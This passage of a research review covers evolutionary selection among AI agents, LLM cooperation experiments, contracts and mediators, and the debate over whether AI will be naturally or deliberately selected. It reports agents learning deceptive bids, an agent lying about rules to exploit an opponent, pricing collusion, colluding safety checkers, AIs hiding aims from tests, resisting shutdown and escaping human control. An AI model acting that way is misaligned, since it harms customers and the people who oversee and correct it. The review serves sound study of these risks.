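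These results depend on which models take part and how strong selection is. They may also depend on the prompt, which said the group "must" reach the target. Four of the five models contributed even when p was 0, so contributing could help nobody. Huynh and colleagues then used neutral wording and told the models that only their own final payoff mattered. With p at 0, Claude Haiku 4.5's average contribution fell from 20.9 units to 0.3, and Gemini's from 20 to 1.4. The calculations of which model would spread used the original prompt, so a different model could spread under different instructions.

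Huynh and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by Luis Celiktemel and colleagues, in which prompts evolved. Selection among individuals led to defection, while selection among groups preserved prompts that helped others. This agrees with the models of group selection, but it would apply in the real world only if something there makes groups compete as groups.

### Side effects of selection

Selection can also change behaviour that nobody rewards or punishes. Pilgrim and colleagues simulated a market of 20 agents that ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their prompts. In each of 25 rounds, the agents had to solve an arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers and earned 100 units for any answer, right or wrong.

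One version of the market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. Another charged 1 unit for every token (a word or part of a word) an agent wrote, regardless of accuracy. Agents started with 1,000 units and were removed if their balance fell below zero. A model call then created a replacement by rewording the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. In both versions, the average agent at first lost a little over 200 units per round, and at that rate its money would have run out in the fifth round.

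The agents never learned the payment rules or how well they had done, so they could not plan for the market. In a comparison version without payments, two random agents disappeared each round and copies of other random agents replaced them. The table shows averages over ten runs of each version.

| | No selection | Fines for wrong answers | Charge for tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, first round | 38% | 37% | 37% |
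| Correct answers, last round | 67% | 94% | 10% |
| Tokens per answer, first round | 310 | 312 | 309 |
| Tokens per answer, last round | 383 | 443 | 160 |
| Founding lineages left, out of 20 | 6.7 | 5.1 | 1.3 |
| Share of the largest lineage | 32% | 47% | 93% |

Charging agents for tokens made accuracy collapse. Agents that work through a problem step by step make fewer mistakes but write more, so selection for short answers also favoured wrong ones. One prompt that evolved in this market began "You are a silent calculator".

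The runs without selection provide the comparison that Vallinder and Hughes lacked. Accuracy seemed to rise in these runs too, although the change was not statistically significant. The model may therefore tend to reword prompts in ways that help agents calculate, which could explain part of the rise to 94%. The fall to 10% was in the opposite direction, so the evidence for selection is stronger in the market that charged for tokens.

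In 8 of the 10 runs with a charge for tokens, all the final agents descended from a single founder. About two agents per round disappeared both in these runs and in the runs without selection, so faster turnover doesn't explain why so few lineages survived; selection does. Shared descent did not make the agents a single decision-maker, because they never interacted and none had any power over the others.

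Agents that can see their results may develop unwanted behaviour without any selection among them. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), Zonghao Ying and colleagues had agents bid for contracts and then rewrite their own instructions. When the rules allowed deception, a Qwen model's win rate rose from 12% to 56%, and its bids became more deceptive. When the rules did not mention deception, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48%, and the study's measure of deception in its bids rose from 0.64 to 0.78.

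Each agent in this experiment learned from its own failures, so the result concerns individual learning rather than selection in a population. It also does not prove that the agents won more because they deceived more. But if deceptive bids do win more contracts, and users copy the most successful bidders, selection would spread deception even among agents that cannot learn. Clients could weaken this effect by checking bidders' claims.

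Cooperation among agents can harm outsiders. Pilgrim and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Yingtao Tian in which two market agents coordinated their prices after another language model gave them strategic advice. This kind of cooperation benefits the agents at their customers' expense.

### From simple games to deployed agents

A serious objection to these experiments is that simple games reveal little about agents in real use. In most of the games above, anonymous players choose from two or three moves with known payoffs, and they cannot talk or leave. Deployed agents can negotiate, recognise one another and use tools, and they answer to owners who may intervene. They might also communicate in ways their developers never intended.

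Some of the experiments support this objection. Willis and colleagues disguised the prisoner's dilemma as situations such as a trade negotiation, but the models still seemed to recognise it and wrote strategies based on game theory. Their play may therefore reflect what they have learned about famous games rather than how they would act in an unfamiliar situation. The story also affected Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which often refused to write an aggressive strategy when the story was about academic scientists who could hide their findings, but not when it was about commercial engineers.

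Models that could identify the better choice did not always make it. Huynh and colleagues asked their models which of two strategies had the higher average payoff. Three models mostly answered correctly and changed their answer with the level of risk, but contributed almost the same amount at low and high risk.

Willis and colleagues also simplify how successful agents spread by assuming that users see one another's payoffs and imitate those who do better. They acknowledge that this leaves out brand loyalty and the cost of switching, and they present their results as evidence of a risk rather than a prediction. The simulations do not test whether competition in the actual AI market works the same way.

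Simple games are still useful for separating causes. In a real market, it would be hard to tell whether cooperation fell because groups had grown, because users had switched models or because the agents had received different instructions. The problem these games model also occurs in practice, and Willis and colleagues cite automated programs that overloaded small code-hosting websites while collecting text to train language models.

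Researchers can make such tests more informative while keeping them controlled. Huynh and colleagues recommend varying the incentives, the partners and the mix of models, and comparing each agent's payoff with the group's welfare. They also suggest including situations in which contributing cannot help anyone, because an agent that still contributes may be following a habit rather than responding to its circumstances. Other work, such as *Benchmarking Cooperation-Sustaining Mechanisms and LLM Agents in Social Dilemmas*, adds institutions that these games leave out.

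In Willis and colleagues' method, each strategy is a program, so developers can also check it before anyone uses it, by reading it and running it against thousands of others. This works only for agents that follow a fixed program. An agent that chooses each action as it goes has no complete strategy to inspect, so developers have to infer how it will behave from the situations they have tested.

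## Contracts, mediators and training that support cooperation

The agents in these experiments had no way to make a binding agreement. Real agents' owners can sign contracts, use intermediaries and keep records, and these institutions can change which behaviour pays. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared four of them:

- **Repetition:** the same agents meet again and remember what happened.
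- **Reputation:** partners change, but each agent sees its new partner's record.
- **Mediation:** an agent can let a third party choose its move. The mediator announces in advance what it will do, depending on who else delegates.
- **Contracts:** agents agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

None of these mechanisms requires agents to care about one another, and all leave agents free to defect. Repetition and reputation work by making future help depend on present behaviour. Contracts and mediators can work even if two agents meet only once.

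### A contract and a mediator for the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two players agree that anyone who cooperates receives a payment M from the other. With b = 3 and c = 1, a player's payoffs are

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | M − 1 |
| Defect | 3 − M | 0 |

If a player receives a payment M for cooperating, then cooperating instead of defecting changes that player's payoff by M − 1, whatever the partner does. The smallest payment that makes cooperation a best move is therefore 1, the cost of helping. At 1 the player is indifferent, and above 1 cooperation is strictly better. If both cooperate, the payments cancel and each player keeps 2.

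Selection favours cooperation whenever the payment to cooperators, M, exceeds the cost of cooperating, c, regardless of the benefit, b. With M = 1.5 and c = 1, cooperators earn 0.5 more than defectors whatever their share of the population, so the replicator equation takes cooperation to 100% from any nonzero starting share. This holds even when agents meet at random, because the payment goes directly to cooperators.

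The contract takes effect only if both players accept it. A player gains nothing by refusing if both would then defect and earn 0. Tewolde and colleagues cite a proof that one-sided promises of payment do not achieve cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. A contract also needs someone who can observe what the players did and enforce the payments.

A mediator can achieve the same result without payments. Suppose it cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. Two delegators earn 2 each. A delegator whose partner defects earns 0, as it would by defecting itself, so delegating is never worse than defecting.

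In a population of delegators and independent defectors, delegators earn 2x on average, where x is their share, and defectors earn 0. Delegators therefore spread from any starting share, though slowly when rare. Unconditional cooperators, which can drift into a population playing tit-for-tat, cannot drift into one of delegators, because the mediator defects against them and they earn −1.

### The theorem behind the four institutions

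Tewolde and colleagues prove one theorem that covers all four institutions, using two standard concepts. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. A subgame perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium from every point in the game onwards, including points the players would never reach by following their strategies.

The second definition, subgame perfect equilibrium, excludes empty threats. Suppose a player threatens to pay 0.3 to fine a free rider after the last round. The threat can support a Nash equilibrium if everyone believes it and nobody free rides, but it can't support a subgame perfect one, because the player would lose 0.3 and gain nothing by carrying it out.

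According to the theorem, if a game has a Nash equilibrium and another outcome that every player strictly prefers, each of the four institutions can sustain the payoffs of the preferred outcome in a subgame perfect equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, the Nash equilibrium is mutual defection and the preferred outcome is mutual cooperation.

In the proof, agents play for the better outcome but return to the original equilibrium if anyone deviates. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, this sustains cooperation if the chance of another round is at least c/b, the same threshold as for tit-for-tat. The threat to defect is credible because defecting is the best reply to a partner who will always defect.

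The result relies on several assumptions:

- All players know the rules, see all past moves and maximise their own expected payoff.
- Under repetition and reputation, another round is likely enough and records go back to the beginning.
- Reputation records also cover earlier partners, so that agents can distinguish a justified refusal to help from free riding.
- The mediator does what it announced.
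- Players can transfer payoffs to one another, and someone enforces the contract.

With shorter records, or with reputations that omit earlier partners' histories, Tewolde and colleagues prove only that a Nash equilibrium exists. The theorem does not determine which equilibrium the players will reach. It can still be an equilibrium for everyone to defect and reject every contract, since no one can change that outcome alone. The theorem also does not cover who would enforce the contract or pay for enforcement.

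Even in theory, defection remains the better choice in a single prisoner's dilemma if players can only talk beforehand or if a third party can only recommend moves.

### How language models used the institutions

Tewolde and colleagues tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. The instructions told each model to maximise its own points and did not name the games. Every combination of models played four social dilemmas:

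- a prisoner's dilemma, in which helping cost 1 and gave the partner 2
- a public goods game for three players, in which the pool grew by half
- the traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers each named a price from 2 to 5. Equal prices earned that amount each. Otherwise the cheaper seller earned the lower price plus 2, and the other earned the lower price minus 2.
- a trust game, in which an investor decided whether to entrust more money to a partner, who decided whether to share the returns.

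With repetition and reputation, agents saw up to three past rounds and had an 80% chance of playing another round. With mediation and contracts, every agent proposed an arrangement and all of them voted on the proposals. They then played under the winning proposal if they accepted it.

The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 is what agents earn if everyone defects and 100 is what they earn if everyone cooperates. The last column gives the average across games after a simulation in which models with higher payoffs became more common.

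| Institution | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Reputation, with partners' histories | 36 | 10 | 2 | 43 | 23 | – |
| Reputation, own record only | 41 | 17 | 4 | 67 | 32 | – |
| Repetition | 77 | 33 | 36 | 89 | 59 | 99 |
| Mediation | 83 | 47 | 67 | 81 | 70 | 100 |
| Contracts | 84 | 88 | 71 | 78 | 80 | 100 |

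Contracts did best on average, followed by mediation. Both could succeed if one agent proposed a good arrangement and the others recognised it. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made contributing at least as good as free riding, whatever the other agents did.

Cooperation fell sharply when partners changed from round to round. Under the reputation mechanism, models usually defected against agents that had defected in the previous round, but they cooperated less with agents that had just cooperated than with agents that had no record. Longer records and a higher chance of another round tended to reduce cooperation under this mechanism, although theory predicts that expecting more rounds should support cooperation.

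Tewolde cautions in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that these results apply to particular versions of the institutions. The reputation system showed agents' past moves but gave agents no shared norm for judging them. Each combination of models also played only three times, so the averages are more reliable than the result of any single pairing.

A high average payoff can also hide large transfers between agents. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude earned an average of 0.85, less than the 1 it would have earned if everyone had defected. Qwen earned 1.78, more than the 1.5 each player gets from full cooperation. These averages varied widely between repetitions, but they show that a contract can raise the total while leaving one party worse off.

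### Why selection had opposite effects

Selection reduced the average score from 7 to 2 without an institution, but raised it to 99 or 100 under repetition, mediation and contracts. In both cases selection favoured the models that earned more, but the institutions changed which models earned more.

Without an institution, GPT-4o was the only model that often cooperated, and the others exploited it. Under mediation, it often failed to delegate and scored 24, while Claude and both versions of Gemini scored 85 to 87. Selection therefore worked against GPT-4o in both settings, because it often cooperated without an institution and often failed to cooperate under mediation.

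In some games, selection favours cooperation without any institution. In a stag hunt that Tewolde and colleagues ran for comparison, selection alone raised the average payoff from 3.67 to 5, the payoff for full cooperation.

The selection simulation changed only the shares of the six models, using payoffs from games they had already played, so no new strategies could appear. It therefore could not reproduce the drift that lets defectors into a population of reciprocators, and it did not test whether someone could build a model that exploits the contracts or the mediator.

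### Learners that ignore one another's learning

Agents can also change their behaviour through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that brought more reward than expected. Developers use it to train language models. An independent learner treats other agents as a fixed part of its surroundings, even though they are learning too.

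Such learners usually end up defecting. At the start, partners' moves hardly depend on the learner's earlier moves, so defecting earns c more per round. Both agents therefore learn to defect, and then neither can gain by cooperating alone. Tuomas Sandholm and Robert Crites found this with small neural networks in 1996.

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) found the same with larger systems. They trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families to maximise their own rewards in three two-player games. All the models ended up playing greedily, even in games where they had cooperated at first.

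### Learners that influence one another

In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced LOLA, a training method in which an agent accounts for how its actions will change what its partner learns. Agents trained this way learned tit-for-tat. But the computation LOLA requires grows with the square of the number of parameters in the network, which makes it impractical for language models.

Piche and colleagues adapted a cheaper method, Advantage Alignment. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the agent's average result in that situation. Ordinary training reinforces each action according to the agent's own advantage. Advantage Alignment adds a second term:

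own advantage + β × (partner's advantage) × (sum of own recent advantages)

Recent rounds count for more in the sum, and β sets the weight of the added term. Suppose helping has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 3 for its partner, and β is 1. If the agent's recent advantages add up to 1, the total is −1 + (1 × 3) = 2, and training reinforces helping. If they add up to −1, the total is −1 + (−1 × 3) = −4, and training discourages it. The agent therefore learns to help partners when its recent rounds have gone well and to withhold help when they have gone badly.

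The most demanding test was a game in which two agents exchanged messages and then divided coins. In each round, the coins were worth ten times as much to one agent as to the other, and each agent knew a different half of the information needed to work out who valued them more. Both did best over time if they told the truth and gave the coins to that agent.

| Training | Payoff with its own kind | Payoff against a selfish agent | Selfish agent's payoff |
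|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward only (selfish) | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Both players' total reward | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Agents trained to maximise the total payoff did best together but were easy to exploit. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, so selfish agents would take over if users copied whichever agents earned more. The payoffs for Advantage Alignment form a stag hunt, so selection would favour these agents once they made up more than about 10% of the population. This calculation is approximate because payoffs varied considerably between training runs.

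Piche and colleagues also trained new agents to earn as much as possible against a fixed opponent. The agent facing GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, learned to exploit it, sometimes by lying about the rules. The agents facing opponents trained with Advantage Alignment learned to cooperate.

The method is not yet reliable. Two of eight training runs produced greedy agents, and training failed when the team tried a model from another family. The method also requires access to the partner's rewards during training, which competing companies might not share.

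Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, obtained cooperation without this access. They trained small neural networks in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against randomly chosen fixed strategies, without knowing which kind of partner it faced. The researchers explain the result in three steps:

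1. Varied partners teach an agent to work out its partner's strategy during a game and adapt to it.
2. An agent that adapts is open to extortion, because an extortioner can make cooperation its best reply.
3. When two learners try to extort each other, each pushes the other towards more cooperation.

Two fixed extortioners earn nothing from each other. Learners can escape this result because each adapts to the other's pressure. But when Weis and colleagues told agents which partner they faced, or trained them only with another learner, both agents defected.

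Influencing a partner's learning does not always lead to cooperation. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), language-model agents steered their partners towards mutual benefit in a stag hunt, but used their influence to exploit them in the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the partners did not try to influence the agents in return.

### Programs that read each other's code

Software agents, unlike people, can also show a partner the code that will determine their next move. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz defined program equilibrium, in which players submit programs that read each other's code before acting, and no player can gain by submitting a different program.

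The simplest example, CliqueBot, cooperates if its partner's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. In the running example, two copies earn 2 each, while a player who submits anything else earns at most 0. This sustains cooperation in a single meeting, but even a one-character difference between the programs prevents it.

DupocBot is more flexible. It searches for a mathematical proof that its partner will cooperate with it, up to a maximum length, and defects if it finds none. If the proof system proves only true statements, nobody can exploit it. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, explain why two copies cooperate, although each seems to be waiting for proof about the other:

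1. Take the claim that DupocBot cooperates with its copy. If the claim has a short enough proof, the search finds it and DupocBot cooperates, so the claim is true.
2. The proof system can establish this from the program's code.
3. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, a system that can prove "if this claim is provable, it is true" can also prove the claim itself.
4. If the search allows long enough proofs, both copies find one and cooperate.

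A program's default move matters when it finds no proof. CupodBot cooperates unless it can prove that its partner will defect, and DupocBot defects unless it can prove that its partner will cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues show that when the two meet, CupodBot cooperates and DupocBot defects. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns one program into the other, so they must make opposite moves, and DupocBot cannot be the one that cooperates while its partner defects.

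Mutual defection is still an equilibrium in these games, and real agents rarely see all of a partner's code. Duclaux and colleagues prove that partial information makes no difference if each player can always switch to a program that looks the same to its partner but acts differently. Tests have the same weakness if an agent can tell them from real use, as Ofria's self-copying programs learned to do. In Duclaux and colleagues' experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency increased both how much cooperation equilibria could sustain and how much selection produced.

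Formal proofs are impractical for most real programs, so *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes that language models read the code and judge what it will do. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested this ability on 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The best model, o4-mini, correctly predicted in 88% of cases whether a program would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. Its accuracy was 84% when the researchers scrambled the names in the code.

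Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents built on the model Kimi K2 write programs for each other to read. They told some agents to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deception, and others to deceive when it helped. Readable code did not ensure that the honest agents won. Under the replicator equation, populations in the repeated prisoner's dilemma could settle on either the honest or the deceptive type. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, the agents told only to maximise their payoff took over.

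Developers sometimes want to prevent cooperation among agents. Some safety methods have one AI system check another's work, and they fail if the two cooperate to hide mistakes. Duclaux and colleagues treat cooperation in their experiments as a model of this kind of collusion. Their results support limiting what such systems can learn about each other, although learning more would help agents that trade or share resources.

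## Whether natural selection will shape AI systems, and towards what

Companies release AI systems, users adopt some and drop others, and developers base new versions on those that succeeded. In 2023, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that this is natural selection and that it will probably favour systems that harm people. He claimed that natural selection may come to shape AI systems more than their designers do, and that it usually produces selfish behaviour.

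### Variation, retention and fitness

Hendrycks starts from three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970:

- Variation: individuals differ from one another.
- Retention: later individuals resemble earlier ones.
- Differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others.

AI systems meet all three conditions for natural selection. Companies offer different models, and users adapt them to different tasks. Even when developers train a model from scratch, they reuse earlier designs, data and training methods. The Price equation requires only some resemblance between one generation and the next, so retention can happen without births.

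Web browsers also meet the conditions, as Hendrycks points out, but nobody expects them to take over. Meeting the conditions means that selection occurs, but doesn't determine how strong it is or what it favours. Hendrycks thinks the strength of selection depends on how quickly AI systems change, how much they vary and how hard their makers compete.

How quickly selection changes a population of AI agents depends on how often firms replace them, because selection acts over generations. Suppose agents that break rules when nobody is watching spread 2% faster per generation than agents that never do. They would grow from 1% of the population to half in 232 generations. That would take more than two centuries if firms replaced their agents once a year, but about four and a half years if they did so every week.

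### How competition could override design

Most developers would prefer to sell safe systems, but safety can reduce their sales or slow them down. A firm that checks every decision its AI makes may lose business to one that doesn't. Hendrycks expects supervisors to check less and less as months pass without a mistake, and firms to hand larger decisions to AI.

He sees a precedent in the history of the field. Engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Later programs taught themselves to play and became much stronger, but their makers could no longer follow their reasoning. Developers accepted this because the new methods worked better.

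War could create even more pressure. Hendrycks imagines a government that sees a 10% risk of losing control if it gives its AI weapons more autonomy, but expects certain defeat if only the enemy does so, and it may well take the risk. If the enemy reasons the same way, the two are in a prisoner's dilemma and both take a risk they didn't want.

By "selfish", Hendrycks means behaviour that helps a system spread at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends anything. This definition is broad enough to include an AI that takes over a job and leaves a worker unemployed, even if it does exactly what the employer wants. A narrower set of traits, such as deceiving supervisors or resisting shutdown, could cause people to lose control. For these traits, Hendrycks relies on plausible cases. For example, if one AI is easy to switch off and another has become essential to a company's daily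 work, the second is more likely to stay in use.

### Kinship, reciprocity and group competition

Evolution has also produced altruism, so Hendrycks considers whether the mechanisms behind it would protect humans.

He expects kin selection to make AI systems favour one another, because they have far more in common with each other than with people. He adds that humans are more closely related to cows than to AIs, and would not want AIs to treat them the way humans treat cows. But relatedness in Hamilton's rule means likeness in strategy, not shared DNA in general, so kin selection does not favour helping cows just because people share genes with them.

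Hendrycks's conclusion about humans still holds after this correction, but his expectation that AIs would side with one another is less well supported. Copies of one model would have a strong reason to help each other, as in Shulman's superorganisms, while models from rival companies would have much less reason to do so. Kin selection alone could therefore produce several competing families of AI systems rather than a single bloc.

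Reciprocity depends on what humans can offer. Suppose an AI gives up 1 unit to help a person, who later returns help worth b units to the AI. By the rule for repeated games, helping is worthwhile only if the chance of another meeting exceeds 1/b. If b is 3, a chance above one third is enough. If b falls to 1.25 because the AI can do most things better itself, the chance must exceed 80%, and if b falls below 1, no number of future meetings makes helping worthwhile. The same limit applies to cooperation based on reputation.

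People can offer more than their labour, because they also own the computers and power stations. Hendrycks considers making AI systems depend on human wellbeing, but expects selection to eventually favour systems that escape this dependence.

Competition between groups would favour AIs that cooperate with people only if groups that include people do better than groups of AIs alone. Hendrycks doubts that they would once AIs are better than people at every mental task. Group competition can also make members helpful to one another and hostile to outsiders. Chimpanzees, for example, cooperate within their troop and attack neighbouring troops.

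Hendrycks also does not trust intelligence to make AI systems moral. That would require that reasoning can discover moral truths, that acting on those truths is good for humans, and that AIs choose to act on them.

This analysis treats people as possible partners of AI systems, but people also decide which systems to copy. The main reply to Hendrycks starts from that fact.

### Domestication

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2024) argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI development resembles dog breeding more than evolution in the wild. Dog breeding meets all of Lewontin's conditions, and competition between dogs to reproduce can be severe. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because breeders kill aggressive dogs or prevent them from mating.

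Boudry and Friederich say that Hendrycks changes definitions partway through his argument. He uses a minimal definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, then predicts selfishness from what happens when nobody directs the selection. They prefer a framework by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith that treats evolution as more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. AI development is far from typical Darwinian evolution on most of them. Engineers make large, planned changes and borrow ideas from rivals, whereas organisms mostly inherit small, undirected changes from their parents. The most important dimension here is whether an intelligent agent does the selecting.

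Hendrycks anticipated this objection and replies that competition often determines what people select. If a company has to choose the most competitive AI to stay in business, its choice has the same effect as natural selection. He also notes that people may be unable to remove a system once they depend on it.

Each side is right about a different part of the process. Human control over copying rules out some ways selfishness could evolve, such as an AI spreading by resisting everyone who tries to stop it. But it does not guarantee systems with the traits people want, because breeders get the traits they reward, along with any side effects. In Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market, for example, selection for short answers also favoured wrong ones. Boudry and Friederich themselves stress that "domesticated" does not mean safe. An army could breed AI systems to kill, just as people have bred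 dogs to fight.

They also argue that competition can make a technology safer. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and the security failures behind the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, despite early predictions that competition would erode its standards.

Airline passengers bear the risk of a crash, so they have a reason to avoid careless airlines. A nuclear plant's customers may live far from it, so its safety depends more on regulators. An AI system that cheats its own user is like the careless airline, and its users may switch to another. If it cheats other people for its user's benefit, the user has less reason to replace it, and only rules or liability would select against it. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI may be harder to regulate than a reactor, because it has far more uses and its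 workings are less transparent.

### Hidden selfishness

Developers, like breeders, can select only on what they can detect, so an AI that understood how they select might behave well in tests and conceal its aims. Boudry and Friederich call this objection nearly circular, because an AI with no selfish aims has nothing to hide. They add that natural selection could be responsible for selfishness only if it built up over many generations without the designers noticing and responding.

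Concealment can evolve without any aim behind it, as it did when Ofria's self-copying programs evolved to slow their copying during tests, so the charge of circularity is too strong. But those programs copied themselves freely outside the tests. In a domesticated population, a hidden trait can spread only if it makes people copy the system more often, for instance because it earns its users more money.

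Imperfect tests can stop a hidden selfish trait from spreading, as long as developers keep running them and the trait's advantage is small. Suppose the trait makes a system spread 5% faster per generation. If tests remove 2% of the systems that have it each generation, the trait still grows by 2.9% per generation relative to systems without it, and rises from one in a thousand to half the population in about 242 generations. If tests remove more than 4.8% each generation, the trait declines.

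### Going feral

A domesticated animal becomes feral when it escapes human control and chooses its own mates. House cats are partly feral, since most of them already choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich say that an AI system would become feral if it copied itself without human supervision, as a computer virus does. They expect the dangers Hendrycks describes if such systems also varied and competed for computing power and money. They disagree with him mainly about whether ordinary market competition would produce this situation.

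An AI would not start evolving just because it escaped. Most computer viruses make exact copies of themselves, so selection has no new variants to act on. A feral AI would need a source of variation, such as rewriting its own code. Boudry and Friederich think that an AI clever enough to do this would plan its changes, so selection still would not be blind.

Human control over the copying of AI systems could also weaken even if no AI escapes. A company may keep the formal right to choose the next version of its AI while letting the current version design it, test it and recommend its release. Control is therefore a matter of degree, and delegation could reduce it gradually.

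In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning about what they call evolvable AI. *Is evolvable AI a threat?*, a post on the blog prior probability, describes this as AI that can copy itself, pass on its traits and undergo some form of natural selection. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, which was involved in the work, says such systems may emerge soon. According to the abstract, which The Living Library reproduces, developments pointing towards them include evolutionary searches for better prompts and models, and agents that reward or deploy themselves.

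According to an article in Stuff, the three researchers accept that control like a breeder's would reduce the danger but argue that a system could still escape. They also expect AI to acquire new abilities faster than organisms do. An AI could work out which function it needs to survive, find code for it and add that code to itself, much as bacteria take up genes from one another.

Boudry and Friederich had drawn almost the opposite conclusion from borrowing, arguing that selection weakens when lineages exchange traits. Evidence from bacteria suggests that both effects are possible. When antibiotic resistance passes between lineages, it can spread very quickly without any single lineage having to take over. Borrowing therefore makes one family of AI systems less likely to replace the rest, but it doesn't make a harmful trait less likely to become common.

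Boudry answered in July 2026 with a commentary subtitled "Why evolvable AI is not yet a Darwinian threat". He takes the danger seriously, and in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* he calls Darwinian selection a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures, in software as well as in living things. The two sides also favour similar precautions. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry propose restricting replication and changing selection pressures so that deception brings no advantage, which amounts to keeping AI domesticated.

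### Could selection favour a wider self?

The essay *Superintelligence Alignment Proposal* accepts that natural selection will overpower human design and that AI systems much more capable than people will try to preserve themselves. But it suggests that such a system might count humans and other living things as part of itself, and so protect them out of self-interest.

The essay suggests that a superintelligent AI planning thousands of years ahead might keep other forms of life as a reserve, because diversity protects life against disaster. After an asteroid ended the dinosaurs' dominance, for example, smaller and more varied animals carried life on. The essay also suggests that the AI might see its essence as the effort to survive, rather than any particular hardware or code, and recognise the same effort in humans.

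An inclusive AI, which spends resources on other life as insurance against disaster, does better in the very long run than a ruthless one, but only if it has not disappeared or lost everything before the disaster comes. Suppose the ruthless AI grows by 5% a year and the inclusive one by 4% because of this spending. If they start out equal, the ruthless AI controls 99.9% of their combined resources after 722 years. If a disaster that only the inclusive AI could survive strikes once in 10,000 years on average, there is a 7% chance that it comes within that time.

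The need for insurance does not clearly protect humans either. An AI could store backups in many places or build a variety of other AIs. Hendrycks expects a selfish AI to create varied offspring rather than exact copies, so that they would not all share one fatal weakness. Even if living things were a better reserve, a small sample of them might be enough.

A commenter on the essay objects that selection among individuals works faster than selection among groups, so humanity would be lost before group selection could save it. The author replies that a superintelligent AI would not need to wait for selection, because it could foresee that its survival depends on the group and choose to identify with the group from the start.

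This reply solves the problem of delay, but even with foresight, a planner that protects others grows more slowly than rivals that don't. It could accept slower growth if it had no serious rivals, had an enforceable agreement with its rivals, or could easily defend what it had. In those cases its own goals would determine what happened to humans, so the hope would depend on planning rather than on selection.

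The argument about a shared effort to survive is weaker. Recognising a shared trait in others does not imply caring about them, since two animals fighting over food both have the will to survive. The essay compares its idea to the transitions in which cells formed bodies, but those transitions depended on close relatedness or joint reproduction. The idea that humans and AI could become one evolutionary individual is still speculative, according to an article by the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology.

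The essay also advises developers to give early systems a broad sense of self and train them to think far ahead. If selection does overpower design, these traits will last only if systems that have them can compete with narrower ones.

### Intelligence or evolution

The AI researcher Ramana Kumar asks whether the future will be better explained by what someone wanted or by what selection favoured. Human planning has changed the planet enormously, which supports the first explanation. But the present world looks more like a competitive market than the work of a single decision-maker, which supports the second. Kumar notes that this is close to asking whether one agent or many will hold power, but the two questions differ because a few agents could also shape the future deliberately.

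One commenter on Kumar's post argues that Darwinian evolution would stop among superintelligent systems, because they could prevent mutations with error-correcting codes that need almost no extra resources. Another replies that such codes keep copies identical but cannot guarantee that an AI's goals stay the same as its reasoning improves. Boudry and Friederich also expect blind selection to matter less as intelligence grows. Humans and their livestock already make up more than 96% of mammal mass, so people influence the evolution of most mammals, measured by weight.

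But even if every agent plans intelligently, the overall result may be unplanned. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is the spread of agriculture, which nobody chose as an overall outcome, although millions of people made deliberate choices along the way. Farming fed more people per area of land than hunting and gathering, so farmers tended to win conflicts over territory. Over thousands of years, other peoples died out, moved away or took up farming, even though early farmers were more malnourished and suffered more disease.

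Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future:

1. A world government bans practices that bring a competitive advantage but that people do not want.
2. Independent powers coordinate well enough to prevent such practices together.
3. Defence is so much easier than attack that each power can ignore the competition.

Assadi finds it hard to see what besides these three conditions could prevent an evolutionary future. If nothing else could, the probability that all three fail is a lower bound on the probability of such a future. He gives no estimate, but if the first condition has a 40% chance of holding, and each of the others has a 40% chance if those before it fail, the lower bound is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. To bring it below 1%, each chance would have to be about 79%.

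The true probability could be higher, because a world government might exist and still fail to restrain competition. It could be lower if an evolutionary future can be avoided without any of the three. For example, if such a future had only a 50% chance of occurring when all three fail, that case would contribute 11% rather than 22%.

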